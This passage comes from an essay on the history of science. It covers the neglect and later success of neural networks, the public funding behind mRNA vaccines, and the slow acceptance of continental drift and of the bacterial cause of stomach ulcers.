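The formula for backpropagation shows one reason why. It multiplies the error at every layer by oⱼ(1 − oⱼ), which is never more than 0.25. After five layers, those factors alone reduce the error to less than a thousandth of its size. Unless large weights make up for this, the early layers barely learn. Networks in the 1990s therefore usually had only one or two hidden layers. Their users also had to choose the number of units, the size of each correction and the starting weights largely by trial and error.

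From the mid-1990s many researchers switched to support vector machines, which Vladimir Vapnik and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs. A support vector machine separates two classes of examples with the boundary that leaves the widest possible gap between them. Training cannot get stuck in a solution that is worse than the best one, so two people who use the same data and settings get the same answer. Under certain assumptions, theorems also limit its error on new examples. On the data sets of the time, which often had only a few thousand examples, it usually did as well as a neural network or better, and it needed less tuning.

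By 2000, the organizers of the field's main conference were pointing out that papers with "neural networks" in the title were less likely to be accepted. Bottou (2017) wrote in *Foreword (Perceptrons. Reissue of the 1988 expanded edition)* that neural network research "died again".

Neural networks "died" as an academic fashion in their second decline, but businesses were using them. LeCun, Bottou and others at Bell Labs had built a network that read handwritten numbers on bank checks. Banks began using it in 1996, and within two years it was reading several million checks a day. Onstad also mentions the use of neural networks in detecting credit fraud. Throughout the second decline, then, there was evidence that neural networks could do useful work, which there had not been during the first.

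The rivals had also changed. Support vector machines learn from examples, as neural networks do, so most of the people who gave up on networks in the 1990s had not gone back to symbolic AI. They agreed with the connectionists that machines should learn from data, but disagreed about how. Their choice was reasonable given the data and computers they had, though it would have been less reasonable to conclude that more data and computing power could never change the result.

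### What CIFAR paid for

Popular histories often credit the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) with keeping neural networks alive. CIFAR, which funds collaboration between researchers from different universities and fields, opened in 1982 and launched its first program, Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and Society, in 1983. Hinton joined in 1987, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). That date fits Onstad's account of his move to Toronto, though CIFAR's *It’s only impossible until it’s not* puts him in the first group of researchers. The program was never mainly about neural networks. CIFAR's summary of its achievements lists computer vision and knowledge representation, a classic subject of symbolic AI.

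Hinton had been teaching in Pittsburgh. He disliked American policy in Central America and the fact that the Department of Defense paid for most American AI research. CIFAR offered him a decent salary and the freedom to work on what he liked. He also had a grant from Canada's main science funding agency.

The 2004 program, Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception, was a more deliberate bet. Hinton proposed it and led it for ten years. Its members included LeCun, Yoshua Bengio, and neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists, according to CIFAR's *Our Story*. In 2005 it held its first summer school, a week in Toronto for 28 people. Published figures for the program's annual cost differ widely, and CIFAR's histories do not resolve the discrepancy.

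Whatever the sum, the program, much like the La Jolla meeting in 1979, gave a few scattered believers in an unpopular method a reason to meet and a way to recruit students. Ilya Sutskever, then one of about ten students in Hinton's laboratory, remembered them as "outsiders" who felt they had "a rare insight". CIFAR is not a neutral judge of its own importance, and nobody can say whether the same people would have succeeded without it. But it backed the right group eight years before most of the field accepted its method.

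### ImageNet, 2012

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way to train deep networks, which have many layers. They first trained one layer at a time to capture the patterns in its input, without giving it any right answers, a step called pretraining. They then used backpropagation only to make final adjustments. The method persuaded a number of researchers that deep networks were worth another try, and within a few years networks were improving speech recognition.

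The result that convinced almost everyone else came from an annual contest based on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs assembled by Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues. Entrants trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The programs had five guesses at the category of each new photograph, and it counted as an error if all five were wrong.

| Entry in 2012 | Errors |
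|---|---|
| Alex Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (neural networks) | 15.3% |
| Runner-up (features designed by people, then a trained classifier) | 26.2% |

The winning networks were convolutional, meaning they applied the same small sets of weights at every position in the image, as LeCun's check reader had. They learned by backpropagation and ran on graphics processors. They cut the error by about two-fifths. The runner-up, which used the older approach, did no better than the previous year's winner, so that approach seemed to have stalled. Within a couple of years, nearly all the leading entries were neural networks.

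Papert thought that the small demonstrations of the 1980s "could have been done in 1970 with ease", and Werbos's experience suggests that he was right. Neglect may therefore have delayed the training method, backpropagation, by about fifteen years. It probably delayed the eventual success of neural networks by much less, since the photographs and processors they needed did not exist in 1970, and backpropagation was in wide use for a quarter of a century before they won.

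LeCun, Bengio and Hinton shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for their work on deep learning. In 2024 Hinton and the physicist John Hopfield won the Nobel Prize in Physics for discoveries that "enable machine learning with artificial neural networks". The Nobel committee focused on Hopfield's model of memory and on the Boltzmann machine, an earlier method for training hidden units that Hinton developed with Sejnowski and David Ackley. Engineers train today's systems with backpropagation and rarely use either.

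### How complete is the vindication?

Connectionism, the program of building or explaining intelligence with networks of simple units, has won on its main practical claim. A network can learn tasks that nobody knows how to program, without anyone deciding what each unit should stand for. Hinton had pressed Rumelhart and McClelland to stop assigning meanings to units in the early 1980s, when their model still had one unit for each letter and word. Language was supposed to be the hardest case. In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn doubted that much of thinking consists of analyzing statistical relations, yet networks trained to predict text now translate and converse fluently.

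Neural networks have done less well as an explanation of the brain. Grossberg objected in 1987 that backpropagation needs each connection's weight in two places at once, for the forward and the backward pass, and that nothing in the brain could plausibly move the weights between them. McClelland agrees that backpropagation was never an accurate picture of the brain. He told Stanford HAI that language models need about 100,000 times more data than a person does to learn a language, and that backpropagation is part of the reason. The field mostly set aside the goal of explaining the brain, but this is hardly a refutation, since the inventors had not claimed to be describing real neurons. Engineers also dropped layer-by-layer pretraining, which had helped revive the field, once better starting weights, units whose signals did not fade, and more labeled data made it unnecessary for most purposes.

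Defenders of symbolic AI make a different objection. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thoughts are built from parts that can be rearranged, so anyone who can think "Mary loves Paul" can also think "Paul loves Mary". In their view, a network could at most be the hardware that runs such a system of symbols. The philosopher Andy Clark took a middle position in 1989. According to Olazaran, Clark held that networks recognize patterns quickly, but that step-by-step reasoning really is symbol manipulation, which brains had to learn to do.

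The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has long favored hybrid systems, argued along these lines in 2025. He noted that leading language models did better on some problems when they could write and run computer programs, and counted this as a success for combining networks with symbols. This is a fair account of how the systems work, and it is closer to Clark's view than to that of the most ambitious connionists, who expected networks to do everything. But it vindicates only part of symbolic AI. Researchers in symbolic AI originally expected people to write down the rules of intelligent behavior, whereas in these hybrids a trained network works out what code to write and when to run it.

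## Was mRNA research starved of money?

mRNA medicines received little public money until about 2010. Katalin Karikó, the biochemist whose story made the field famous, spent most of her career without a grant of her own, and her university demoted her. But the discovery that won her a share of a 2023 Nobel Prize did have government support, through a grant her collaborator Drew Weissman held for closely related work. American agencies also put at least $337 million into the technology before COVID-19.

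### Giving cells instructions

A cell copies its mRNA from its DNA, uses it to build a protein and soon breaks it down. If doctors could put laboratory-made mRNA into a patient's cells, the cells would make whatever protein it encoded. The protein could be a hormone the patient lacks, or a piece of a virus that trains the immune system to recognize the whole virus.

A vaccine maker who knows a virus's genes can produce the mRNA in hours, whereas growing a weakened virus takes months. Early experiments were encouraging. In 1989 Robert Malone and his colleagues packed mRNA into fatty bubbles called liposomes and got cells in a dish to make the protein it encoded. A year later Jon Wolff's group got muscle cells in living mice to make protein from mRNA.

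Researchers had to overcome three obstacles to turn these experiments into a medicine. First, mRNA is fragile, and enzymes that destroy it are nearly everywhere. Second, it triggers an immune response, because many viruses carry their genes as RNA and cells treat unfamiliar RNA as a sign of infection. Sensors called Toll-like receptors detect it, and the cell may then stop making proteins and destroy the RNA. Injected mRNA could cause enough inflammation to send animals into shock. Third, mRNA is large and negatively charged, so it cannot cross a cell's fatty membrane unaided.

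### Pseudouridine and lipid nanoparticles

Karikó and Weissman solved the problem of the immune reaction to laboratory-made RNA. A cell's own RNA does not trigger this reaction, and much of it carries small chemical changes that laboratory-made RNA lacks. They suspected that immune sensors were responding to the absence of these changes.

Uridine is one of RNA's four building blocks. In 2005 Karikó and Weissman reported that mRNA made with certain altered building blocks no longer triggered the sensors. They chose to develop pseudouridine, which has the same atoms as uridine but a different bond between its base and its sugar. The cell still reads it as uridine, so it builds the same protein. In 2008 they showed that pseudouridine also made the mRNA more stable and led cells to make more protein from it. The COVID-19 vaccines use a close relative, N1-methylpseudouridine, which works even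 better.

Lipid nanoparticles, tiny droplets of fat that enclose the mRNA, dealt with the other two obstacles. Their main ingredient is a fat whose charge depends on acidity. In an acidic solution, the fat is positively charged and binds to the negatively charged mRNA. In the blood, it is nearly neutral, which makes it less toxic, and the droplet shields the mRNA from enzymes. A cell that takes in the droplet encloses it in a small compartment, which turns acidic. The fat becomes positively charged again and helps break the compartment open, releasing the mRNA into the cell.

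These droplets came from a separate line of research. The laboratory and companies of the Canadian biochemist Pieter Cullis developed them from the late 1990s, according to a history in Nature quoted by his former institute, the UBC Life Sciences Institute. The researchers wanted to deliver short strands of RNA that switch genes off, and one such drug now treats a rare inherited disease. Casadevall (2021), in *The mRNA vaccine revolution is the dividend from decades of basic science*, calls this delivery work perhaps the most underrated contribution to the vaccines.

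### Karikó's career

Karikó moved from Hungary to the United States in 1985 and joined the cardiologist Elliot Barnathan's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) in 1989. Most of their colleagues were excited about gene therapy, which uses DNA. Barnathan said that treating disease with RNA was "completely heretical at the time", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A Penn official once told Katalin Karikó*. In her early years at Penn, government agencies, private funders and the university's own research foundation all turned down her funding applications.

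Penn demoted Karikó from a faculty position in 1995 because her superiors thought the mRNA work was unproductive, according to Times Higher Education's *Vaccine pioneers overcame rejection and demotion to win Nobel* (2023). When Barnathan left in 1997, a young doctor named David Langer persuaded the neurosurgery department to take her on. Soon afterwards, at a photocopier, she met Weissman, an immunologist who wanted to make an HIV vaccine. Every year her department head reminded her that Penn judged its scientists by the dollars they brought in per square foot of laboratory space. Langer told Penn's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian (2023), that the department thought the $35,000 spent on Karikó could have supported a new scientist instead.

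The 2005 paper did not change Karikó's position much. Three journals had rejected it, one of them as "an incremental advancement", according to Pederson's *Tributaries of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine*. For a long time other scientists cited it only a few times a year. When she asked to return to the faculty in 2010, administrators told her that she was "not of faculty quality" and that people demoted at Penn could not be promoted back. She appealed and won, but after losing her laboratory space she left in 2013 for BioNTech, a German mRNA company.

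Penn owned the patents on the discovery. Karikó and Weissman tried for years to license them for their own small company, RNARx, but could not afford the fee. Penn eventually licensed them to Cellscript, a laboratory supply company, for $300,000. In 2017 Cellscript sold rights to Moderna and BioNTech, whose mRNA vaccines later reached the public. Penn has since earned about $1.2 billion from the vaccines.

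### What the grant records show

Weissman told reporters in 2023 that he and Karikó "could not get funding or publication". The records of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, show that this was only partly true. KEI's *Foundational mRNA patents are subject to the Bayh-Dole Act provisions*, from a group that campaigns on access to medicines, counts their NIH projects:

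| | Projects led | Years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weissman | 42 | 1998–2020 | $18.3 million |
| Karikó | 4 | 2007–2011 | $1.2 million |

(These "projects" are probably single years of grants, since the NIH database lists each year separately. Weissman's total also covers all of his NIH research, whether or not it involved mRNA.)

One of Weissman's grants was for an mRNA vaccine against HIV. It began in 2001 or 2002 and paid $396,250 in 2003, according to Grantome, a website that copies NIH's records. Weissman planned to load the mRNA into dendritic cells, which show pieces of a virus to the rest of the immune system. In his proposal, he treated RNA's tendency to activate these cells as an advantage, since a vaccine is supposed to provoke the immune system. Karikó mainly wanted to use mRNA to make patients' cells produce therapeutic proteins, and the same tendency was a serious problem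 for that use.

When Weissman applied to renew the grant, he listed RNA that avoids the immune sensors among the results of the first period, as Grantome's copy of the summary shows. At least six of the patents also acknowledge government funding. NIH therefore helped pay for the discovery, but through an HIV project whose reviewers specialized in AIDS research. NIH did not fund other proposals from Karikó and Weissman, so Weissman's complaint may be fair for those.

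Karikó's first NIH project of her own dates from 2007, eighteen years after she came to Penn. NIH also gave RNARx $399,305 in 2009 and $400,120 in 2010 to develop mRNA for erythropoietin, a hormone that increases the number of red blood cells. These two payments probably make up most of her total. The research had produced results by 2012, when Karikó's team reported that less than a millionth of a gram of the mRNA was enough to raise red blood cell production in mice.

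### Where the $337 million went

Lalani, Nagar and colleagues made the most careful estimate of American public funding before the pandemic in *US public investment in development of mRNA covid-19 vaccines* (The BMJ, 2023). They used 121 patents and histories of the field to identify 205 researchers. They then searched for NIH grants led by these researchers on any of four inventions: lipid nanoparticles, the making or modifying of RNA, the shape of the coronavirus's spike protein, and RNA vaccines for people. They found 34 grants directly related to the vaccines and added contracts from two other agencies.

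| Agency | 1985–2019, in 2022 dollars | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | $116 million | Laboratory research and some clinical trials |
| Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) | $148 million | One award to Moderna in 2016 for a Zika vaccine |
| Department of Defense | $72 million | Vaccine development at CureVac and Moderna, from 2011 |

The timing of the funding matters more than the total. Nearly two-thirds of the money came after 2010, from BARDA and the Department of Defense, and went to companies. NIH spent less than $1 million a year on these grants in the early period and more than $10 million in 2019, averaging a little over $3 million a year over the 35 years. By comparison, it spent $439 million on a malaria vaccine between 2014 and 2021 alone.

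Lalani and colleagues think their total is much too low because it leaves out money from private investors, foundations and other governments, including Canada, which had paid for much of the work on lipid nanoparticles, and Germany, which had supported BioNTech's founders since the late 1990s. It also leaves out $5.9 billion in NIH grants that were only indirectly related. Another study put NIH's spending on mRNA vaccines before 2020 at $943 million, though Lalani and colleagues consider its search terms too broad. Even that larger figure is about one-twentieth of the $17.2 billion the same study found for vaccine technologies of all kinds.

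Both estimates also depend on hindsight, since nobody in 1995 had a budget for mRNA COVID-19 vaccines. The grants that Lalani and colleagues found include some for research on the shape of viral proteins, which scientists could lead without believing in mRNA. A field can look well funded in retrospect because it drew on work from several well-funded neighboring fields, even if the people trying to combine that work had trouble paying for their experiments.

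The field had money while Karikó did not, partly because NIH gives each grant to a named leader for a specific project, usually aimed at a disease. Weissman had a secure position from which to apply, and he could present mRNA as a way to fight HIV, which had plenty of funding. Karikó was proposing mRNA itself as a new kind of medicine. She could do the research on a colleague's grant, but Penn judged her by the money she raised herself, so contributing to a funded project did little for her standing, and she was neglected for much longer than mRNA research was.

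### Would more money have brought the vaccines sooner?

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, argues that a lack of money was the main limit on mRNA research. Its main evidence is from 2020, when Operation Warp Speed, the American program to speed up COVID-19 vaccines, had $18 billion to spend. Design and manufacturing problems that had lingered for years were solved within months. The first clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine for COVID-19 began in March, and American regulators authorized two such vaccines in December.

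But the speed of vaccine development in 2020 shows what money could do once the component technologies existed. Karikó and Weissman's paper was fifteen years old by then. Their group did not publish a study of modified mRNA in lipid nanoparticles in mice until 2015, the same year as the first work showing the benefits of N1-methylpseudouridine. In 2016 researchers worked out the shape of a human coronavirus's spike protein before the virus enters a cell, which helped NIH scientists design a stable version for the vaccines. An mRNA vaccine for rabies or flu would not have needed the spike research, but any mRNA vaccine needed a way to get the mRNA into cells.

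The grant records support the people who stress delivery. Weissman's renewed project still listed a way of delivering mRNA in the body among its aims. The RNARx project left the choice of a delivery system to its second phase. The solution came largely from scientists who were trying to switch genes off, so more money for Karikó in the 1990s might not have produced it. More money for delivery research might have done, which makes delivery partly a funding problem too. (Lipid nanoparticles are an example of an enabling technology, a tool from outside a program without which its central claim cannot be shown to work.)

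Related vaccines had also disappointed. DNA vaccines raised high hopes in the 1990s but mostly failed to fulfill them. In 2007, a Merck HIV vaccine that used a common virus to carry HIV genes into cells turned out to have no benefit, and some evidence suggested that it had made infections more likely or worse. When Dan Wattendorf began an mRNA program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, around 2010, most of the industry experts he consulted were skeptical. IFP itself calls the doubts "arguably a reasonable evaluation" of the facts known at the time.

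I give these failures less weight than the delivery problem, because most of them involved HIV, which mutates constantly, and no kind of vaccine has worked against it. Merck's approach later became the basis of the AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson vaccines for COVID-19.

Failures against HIV were weak evidence about what the same methods could do against an easier virus, and researchers knew at the time how unusual HIV was.

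Some of the delay came from researchers not knowing about earlier work, which had little to do with money or delivery. In 2007 and 2008 Luigi Warren, a researcher at Harvard Medical School, was struggling to get mRNA past cells' defenses. He was close to giving up when someone from a nearby laboratory mentioned Karikó and Weissman's paper, which had solved his problem years before. His work with Derrick Rossi led to the founding of Moderna in 2010. Large drug companies had a separate reason to stay away, since vaccines cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, usually fail in trials and earn little.

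The case for blaming funders is therefore weak for the 1990s, when all three obstacles remained, and stronger for the years just after 2005. By then one of the main objections to mRNA had been largely answered, but few people noticed. Testing the modified molecule with the delivery systems already under development would have cost a few million dollars and might have saved several years. It would not have replaced the $2.4 billion that the US government spent on research, trials and manufacturing during the pandemic, or the $29.2 billion it spent on doses, and it is hard to see who would have paid such sums without an emergency.

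### Cuts after the vaccines succeeded

COVID-19 vaccines of all kinds prevented an estimated 20 million deaths in their first year, and about 92 percent of fully vaccinated Americans received an mRNA vaccine. Yet in 2025 the US government began to withdraw support for developing more mRNA vaccines. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* reports that in May the government canceled a contract worth nearly $600 million with Moderna for a bird flu vaccine. On August 5 HHS, the federal health department, announced that BARDA was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million and would start no new ones. A few late-stage contracts were allowed to finish, and the decision did not affect other uses of mRNA.

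On paper, the canceled work was worth about three times all the direct funding that Lalani and colleagues found for the 35 years before the pandemic.

Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said the data showed that mRNA vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu", and promised to move the money to vaccines that keep working as viruses mutate. Protection against catching COVID-19 does fade, and new variants partly evade it. But the vaccines protect much better against severe illness and death, and preventing those is the main reason to vaccinate people. The Washington Post's *RFK Jr. announces end to some mRNA contracts* (2025) describes months of pressure from anti-vaccine activists before the decision. Madad's *Why Defunding mRNA Vaccine Research Is a Catastrophic Mistake* calls the cuts a dangerous reversal that puts millions of lives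 at risk.

The doubters of the 1990s had no working mRNA medicine to look at, but Kennedy canceled the projects after billions of people had received COVID-19 vaccines. Success had not secured the field's public funding, though it had brought other sources of support. A Food and Drug Administration panel has since unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, according to BioPharma Dive's *Vaccine development*. *Cancer vaccines based on mRNA advance, despite US cuts* (Steenhuysen, 2026) reports that researchers presented more than 130 studies on mRNA cancer vaccines at a large cancer meeting in Chicago in June 2026. BioNTech, which set out to treat cancer and was short of cash in 2019, has put some of its COVID-19 vaccine earnings into that work.

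## What other rejected ideas were later accepted, and what changed minds?

The disputes over neural networks and mRNA were mostly about whether a technology would work. Four other famous disputes were about facts of nature: whether continents move, whether bacteria cause stomach ulcers, whether genes can change their place on a chromosome, and whether a solid can be orderly without repeating itself. In each case the doubted idea was eventually accepted, after anywhere from a few years to more than fifty. Only the ulcer research had serious trouble getting funding, and the objectors had a good argument in all four cases.

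### Wegener's evidence for continental drift

Alfred Wegener (1880–1930), a German meteorologist, argued from 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and since drifted apart. Mapmakers had noticed centuries earlier that the edges of the continents fit together. Fossils of the same plants and animals turned up on both sides of an ocean, and so did matching rock formations. Wegener added evidence of past climates, which made more sense if the continents had moved between climate zones.

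Geologists already had an explanation for the fossils. They thought the Earth was cooling and shrinking, which wrinkled its surface like the skin of a drying apple. The Austrian geologist Eduard Suess believed that a huge southern continent had once joined India, Africa and South America, and that parts of it had collapsed to form the ocean floor.

This theory was failing by the early twentieth century, as the historian of science Naomi Oreskes explains in *Continental Drift*. Geologists mapping the Alps and the Appalachians found rock layers squeezed together by hundreds of miles, far more than shrinking could explain. Physicists discovered that radioactive rocks give off heat, so the Earth need not be steadily cooling. Gravity measurements showed that continents float on denser material, so a continent could not sink and become ocean floor. Wegener argued that because the fossils required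 a connection between the continents and the gravity measurements ruled out a sunken one, the continents themselves must have moved sideways.

### The missing mechanism

The best objection to continental drift was that nobody knew of a force strong enough to move a continent. Wegener suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents toward the equator, an effect that is real but much too weak. Earthquake waves also travel through the rock below the continents as they would through a rigid solid, and it was hard to see how a continent could move through it. Harold Jeffreys, a British astronomer and geophysicist, was the best-known critic to raise such objections. In an essay that Corneliussen discusses in *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change*, Oreskes grants that Jeffreys's view had "a strong mathematical basis". But Jeffreys didn't change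 his view as the evidence against it mounted.

Other scientists soon proposed better mechanisms. Reginald Daly, a Harvard geologist, thought continents might slide downhill under their own weight. John Joly, an Irish geologist, suggested that radioactive heat builds up until the layer below the continents partly melts and lets them move. Around 1930 the British geologist Arthur Holmes argued that this heat makes the rock circulate. Hot rock rises, spreads sideways, cools and sinks again, carrying the continents along. Holmes also answered the point about earthquake waves by explaining that a material can be rigid under a sudden shock and still flow under slow, steady pressure. Scandinavia provided some evidence for this, because it has been rising since its ice sheets melted.

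Many geologists thought Holmes had found the cause of continental drift, and a version of his idea is now standard. Oreskes therefore says that the usual explanation for Wegener's rejection, his lack of a mechanism, is false.

### Why Americans were more hostile than Europeans

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift*, Oreskes argues that drift conflicted with the way American geologists thought they should do science. Many of them believed that a good scientist keeps several hypotheses open and weighs them against observations. Wegener seemed to them to have started with the answer and gone looking for evidence.

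American surveyors also rejected continental drift because it conflicted with an assumption that had worked well for them. They had predicted variations in gravity across the United States very precisely by assuming that mountains stand high because the crust under them is less dense. Colliding continents would instead make the crust thicker in some places than in others.

Continental drift also conflicted with the principle that the present is the key to the past. Geologists inferred ancient climates from fossils by assuming that tropical places have tropical animals. If the arrangement of the continents could change the climate everywhere, they could no longer rely on that assumption.

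Geography probably mattered too. NCSE's *The Rocky Road to Acceptance, Part 2* points out that few North American geologists worked in the Southern Hemisphere, where some of the strongest evidence was. In 1933 two North American geologists, Charles Schuchert and Bailey Willis, explained the fossils without drift by proposing that narrow land bridges, like the one at Panama, had risen between the continents and later sunk. The only evidence for these bridges was the fossils they were supposed to explain, but most American geologists were satisfied. The South African geologist Alexander du Toit published a thorough survey of the evidence for drift in 1937, but it had little effect in North America.

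Historians often blame the American rejection of continental drift on a symposium that petroleum geologists held in New York in 1926. *American Intransigence* (2007) disputes this, because Americans had already discussed drift at length and the papers against Wegener were not strong enough to justify rejecting every version of it.

Oreskes is convincing about the difference between American and European reactions to drift. Europeans had no better mechanism for it, so the lack of one can't explain why Americans were so much angrier. Her claim that evidence was never the problem is less clear. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought*, quotes a rival account in which scientists couldn't rigorously test drift with the techniques they had. That seems right for the 1930s, when a geologist determined to believe in land bridges could fit them to almost any fossil.

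Wegener stayed employed as a scientist despite the rejection of his theory. He worked at the German Naval Observatory and the University of Hamburg before taking a secure post at the University of Graz, according to Skeptic magazine. His reputation as a meteorologist didn't depend on what geologists thought of him. He died on an expedition to Greenland in 1930, more than thirty years before new evidence settled the debate.

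### The stripes on the sea floor

In the 1950s two British groups began studying the magnetism of old rocks, many of which record the direction of the Earth's magnetic field at the time they formed. The groups found that rocks had moved relative to the magnetic poles, so either the poles or the continents had shifted. If only the poles had moved, every continent should show the same shift. By the late 1950s a comparison of India and Australia had found different shifts, which pointed to moving continents.

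The American geologist Harry Hess then revived Holmes's idea. He suggested that the ocean floor pulls apart along ocean ridges, new rock fills the gap, and old floor sinks back into the Earth at deep trenches. Most geophysicists at first rejected this idea, known as "sea-floor spreading", according to Linda Hall Library's *Drummond Matthews*.

Survey ships, meanwhile, had found an odd pattern of stronger and weaker magnetism across the sea floor. In 1963 Fred Vine, a first-year graduate student at Cambridge, and Drummond Matthews explained it in *Magnetic anomalies over oceanic ridges*. They combined sea-floor spreading with another recent proposal, that the Earth's magnetic field has repeatedly reversed, so that a compass needle would have pointed south. Their explanation works like this:

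1. Molten rock rises at a ridge and cools, and the magnetic grains in it line up with the Earth's field.
2. The sea floor spreads, splitting the new strip of rock in two and carrying the halves away in opposite directions.
3. The field reverses, and the next strip of rock records the opposite direction.

The result is parallel stripes that are mirrored across the ridge. The width of a stripe is the speed of spreading multiplied by the time between reversals. If the sea floor moves away from the ridge at 2 centimeters a year and the field stays the same for a million years, the stripe on each side is 20 kilometers wide. Long and short intervals between reversals should therefore appear as wide and narrow stripes in the same order. Land bridges or a shrinking Earth would give no reason to expect this pattern.

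Lawrence Morley, a Canadian geophysicist, had the same idea and submitted it to two journals in early 1963. Both rejected it as too speculative, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Seafloor Spreading (1963)*. Nature, one of the two, published Vine and Matthews's paper that September.

The data to test the idea already existed, because the US Office of Naval Research, which had also paid for Rosenblatt's perceptron, had funded surveys of the sea floor for military reasons since the Second World War. By 1966 British and American scientists had used the data to confirm the prediction. Over the next two years others worked out that the Earth's outer shell consists of rigid plates that carry the continents. By the early 1970s plate tectonics was the central theory of the earth sciences.

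Plate tectonics explained what carries the continents, but the magnetic stripes on the seafloor recorded motion without revealing the force behind it. Geologists accepted the motion anyway. The lack of a mechanism had been a fair reason to doubt Wegener, but it mattered much less once there was a good enough record of movement.

### Bacteria and stomach ulcers

Robin Warren, a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, noticed spiral bacteria in a stomach sample in 1979. Most doctors believed the stomach was too acidic for bacteria. Barry Marshall, a trainee physician, joined him in 1981. More than thirty attempts to grow the bacteria failed, partly because laboratory staff threw the dishes away after two days. Over Easter in 1982, staff left a dish in the incubator for five days, and colonies appeared. The species is now called *Helicobacter pylori*.

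That year Marshall and Warren examined 100 patients. They found the bacteria in all 13 who had ulcers in the duodenum, the first part of the intestine, and in 77 percent of those with stomach ulcers, according to the Lasker Foundation's *Gut feeling*. Marshall concluded that bacteria probably caused ulcers. He submitted a talk on this to the Australian gastroenterology society, which rejected it but accepted 59 of the 67 submissions, according to the philosopher Paul Thagard's *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (1997).

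The gastroenterologists had good reasons for doubt. Drugs that reduce stomach acid healed more than 90 percent of ulcers, compared with about 30 percent for a placebo, according to the medical blog Science-Based Medicine. The bacteria might have been harmless, or might have moved into tissue that was already damaged. Most people who carry them never get an ulcer. But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped taking the drugs, so acid could not fully explain them. In *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (1997), Thagard calls the evidence for Marshall's theory in the mid-1980s "meager", and says that even researchers who found the theory interesting disliked how hard Marshall pushed it. Walter Peterson, a skeptic who later became Marshall's friend, thought he "came across as a zealot, as opposed to a scientist", according to Neale's *25 Years in Peptic Ulcers* (2009).

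In 1984 Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria. He developed gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, and recovered without getting an ulcer. The experiment showed that the bacteria could make a healthy stomach sick, but not that they cause ulcers, although popular accounts often treat it as proof that they do.

Clinical trials showed that ulcers were much less likely to return once the bacteria were gone. In a trial in Perth from 1985 to 1987, ulcers returned within a year in 84 percent of patients who still had the bacteria and 21 percent of those who no longer did. Critics pointed out that many patients had taken bismuth, which might heal ulcers in some other way. Bismuth also darkens stools, so patients could guess which treatment they were getting. A 1993 Austrian trial therefore left out bismuth. Ulcers came back in 85 percent of patients on an acid-reducing drug alone, but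 in 2 percent of those who also took antibiotics. In February 1994, an expert panel convened by the National Institutes of Health recommended antibiotics for ulcer patients with the infection.

Opinion therefore turned within ten years of Marshall and Warren's main paper, which is quick for a change in what doctors think causes a common disease. Microbiologists accepted the bacterial theory first because they had no theory of ulcers to give up. Several began finding the bacteria in their own patients after Marshall spoke at a meeting in Brussels in 1983, and their interest made gastroenterologists pay attention. At one point Marshall believed that only a new generation of gastroenterologists would accept his theory, but he recalls in his Nobel autobiography, *Barry J. Marshall*, that three of his leading American critics, including Peterson, set out to disprove it and ended up leading the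 research. Practicing doctors were slower, and many were still prescribing only antacids in 1996.

Marshall did have trouble getting funding. In late 1982 he learned that Royal Perth would not renew his contract. The smaller Fremantle Hospital found him a post and covered his costs, and he spent two years there "officially unfunded" while he developed the first effective treatments. At the end of 1984, Australia's medical research council agreed to pay for the Perth trial. Procter & Gamble, which sold a bismuth drug, later funded a fellowship for him in the United States. Thagard adds that government agencies in the United States and Canada were slow to see the work's importance, so many early researchers used money from other projects. Drug companies had little reason to pay for trials of cheap antibiotics that anyone could sell.

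### Palmer and Lykoudis

Almost nobody was pursuing the bacterial theory of ulcers by 1954, so the mistaken study usually blamed for holding it back for thirty years can hardly be why researchers abandoned it. In that study, the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in the stomachs of 1,180 people, but his staining method was unsuitable for detecting spiral bacteria. For *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Acid came up in 145 of them, but only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause. By then, earlier researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, others had failed to reproduce their results, and surgery to reduce acid seemed to work.

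John Lykoudis, a Greek general practitioner, is much less famous than Marshall but has the strongest claim to having been neglected. He began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have cured nearly all of 30,000 patients. In 1967 he asked the health minister for a trial in which 50 patients would receive his drug and 50 the standard treatment. The authorities refused, and the following year a medical disciplinary committee fined him 4,000 drachmas. He died in 1980, shortly before Marshall and Warren began working together.

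Science-Based Medicine observes that Lykoudis looked just like a quack at the time. He had testimonials and a secret-sounding pill, and he never saw or grew the bacterium he was supposedly killing. But he wrote that the experts' refusal to approve his drug was "understandable, but their refusal to test it is not". He was distinguishing between accepting an idea and pursuing it, and I think he was right. A trial of 100 patients would have been cheap, and useful even if the drug had failed, because so many people were taking it.

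### McClintock's moving genes

Barbara McClintock studied maize at a Carnegie Institution laboratory in New York. In 1948 she reported that a site where chromosomes tended to break could move to a different place on a chromosome, which no gene was known to do. Such movable elements explain why some kernels are speckled. An element that lands in a pigment gene switches it off, so the kernel loses its color. If the element jumps out in one cell while the kernel is growing, that cell's descendants form a colored spot.

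In the popular version of Barbara McClintock's story, nobody believed her. Citizendium's *Barbara McClintock* says that she met with skepticism and stopped publishing her data in 1953, and that others appreciated her work only in the 1970s and 1980s. She won a Nobel Prize in 1983.

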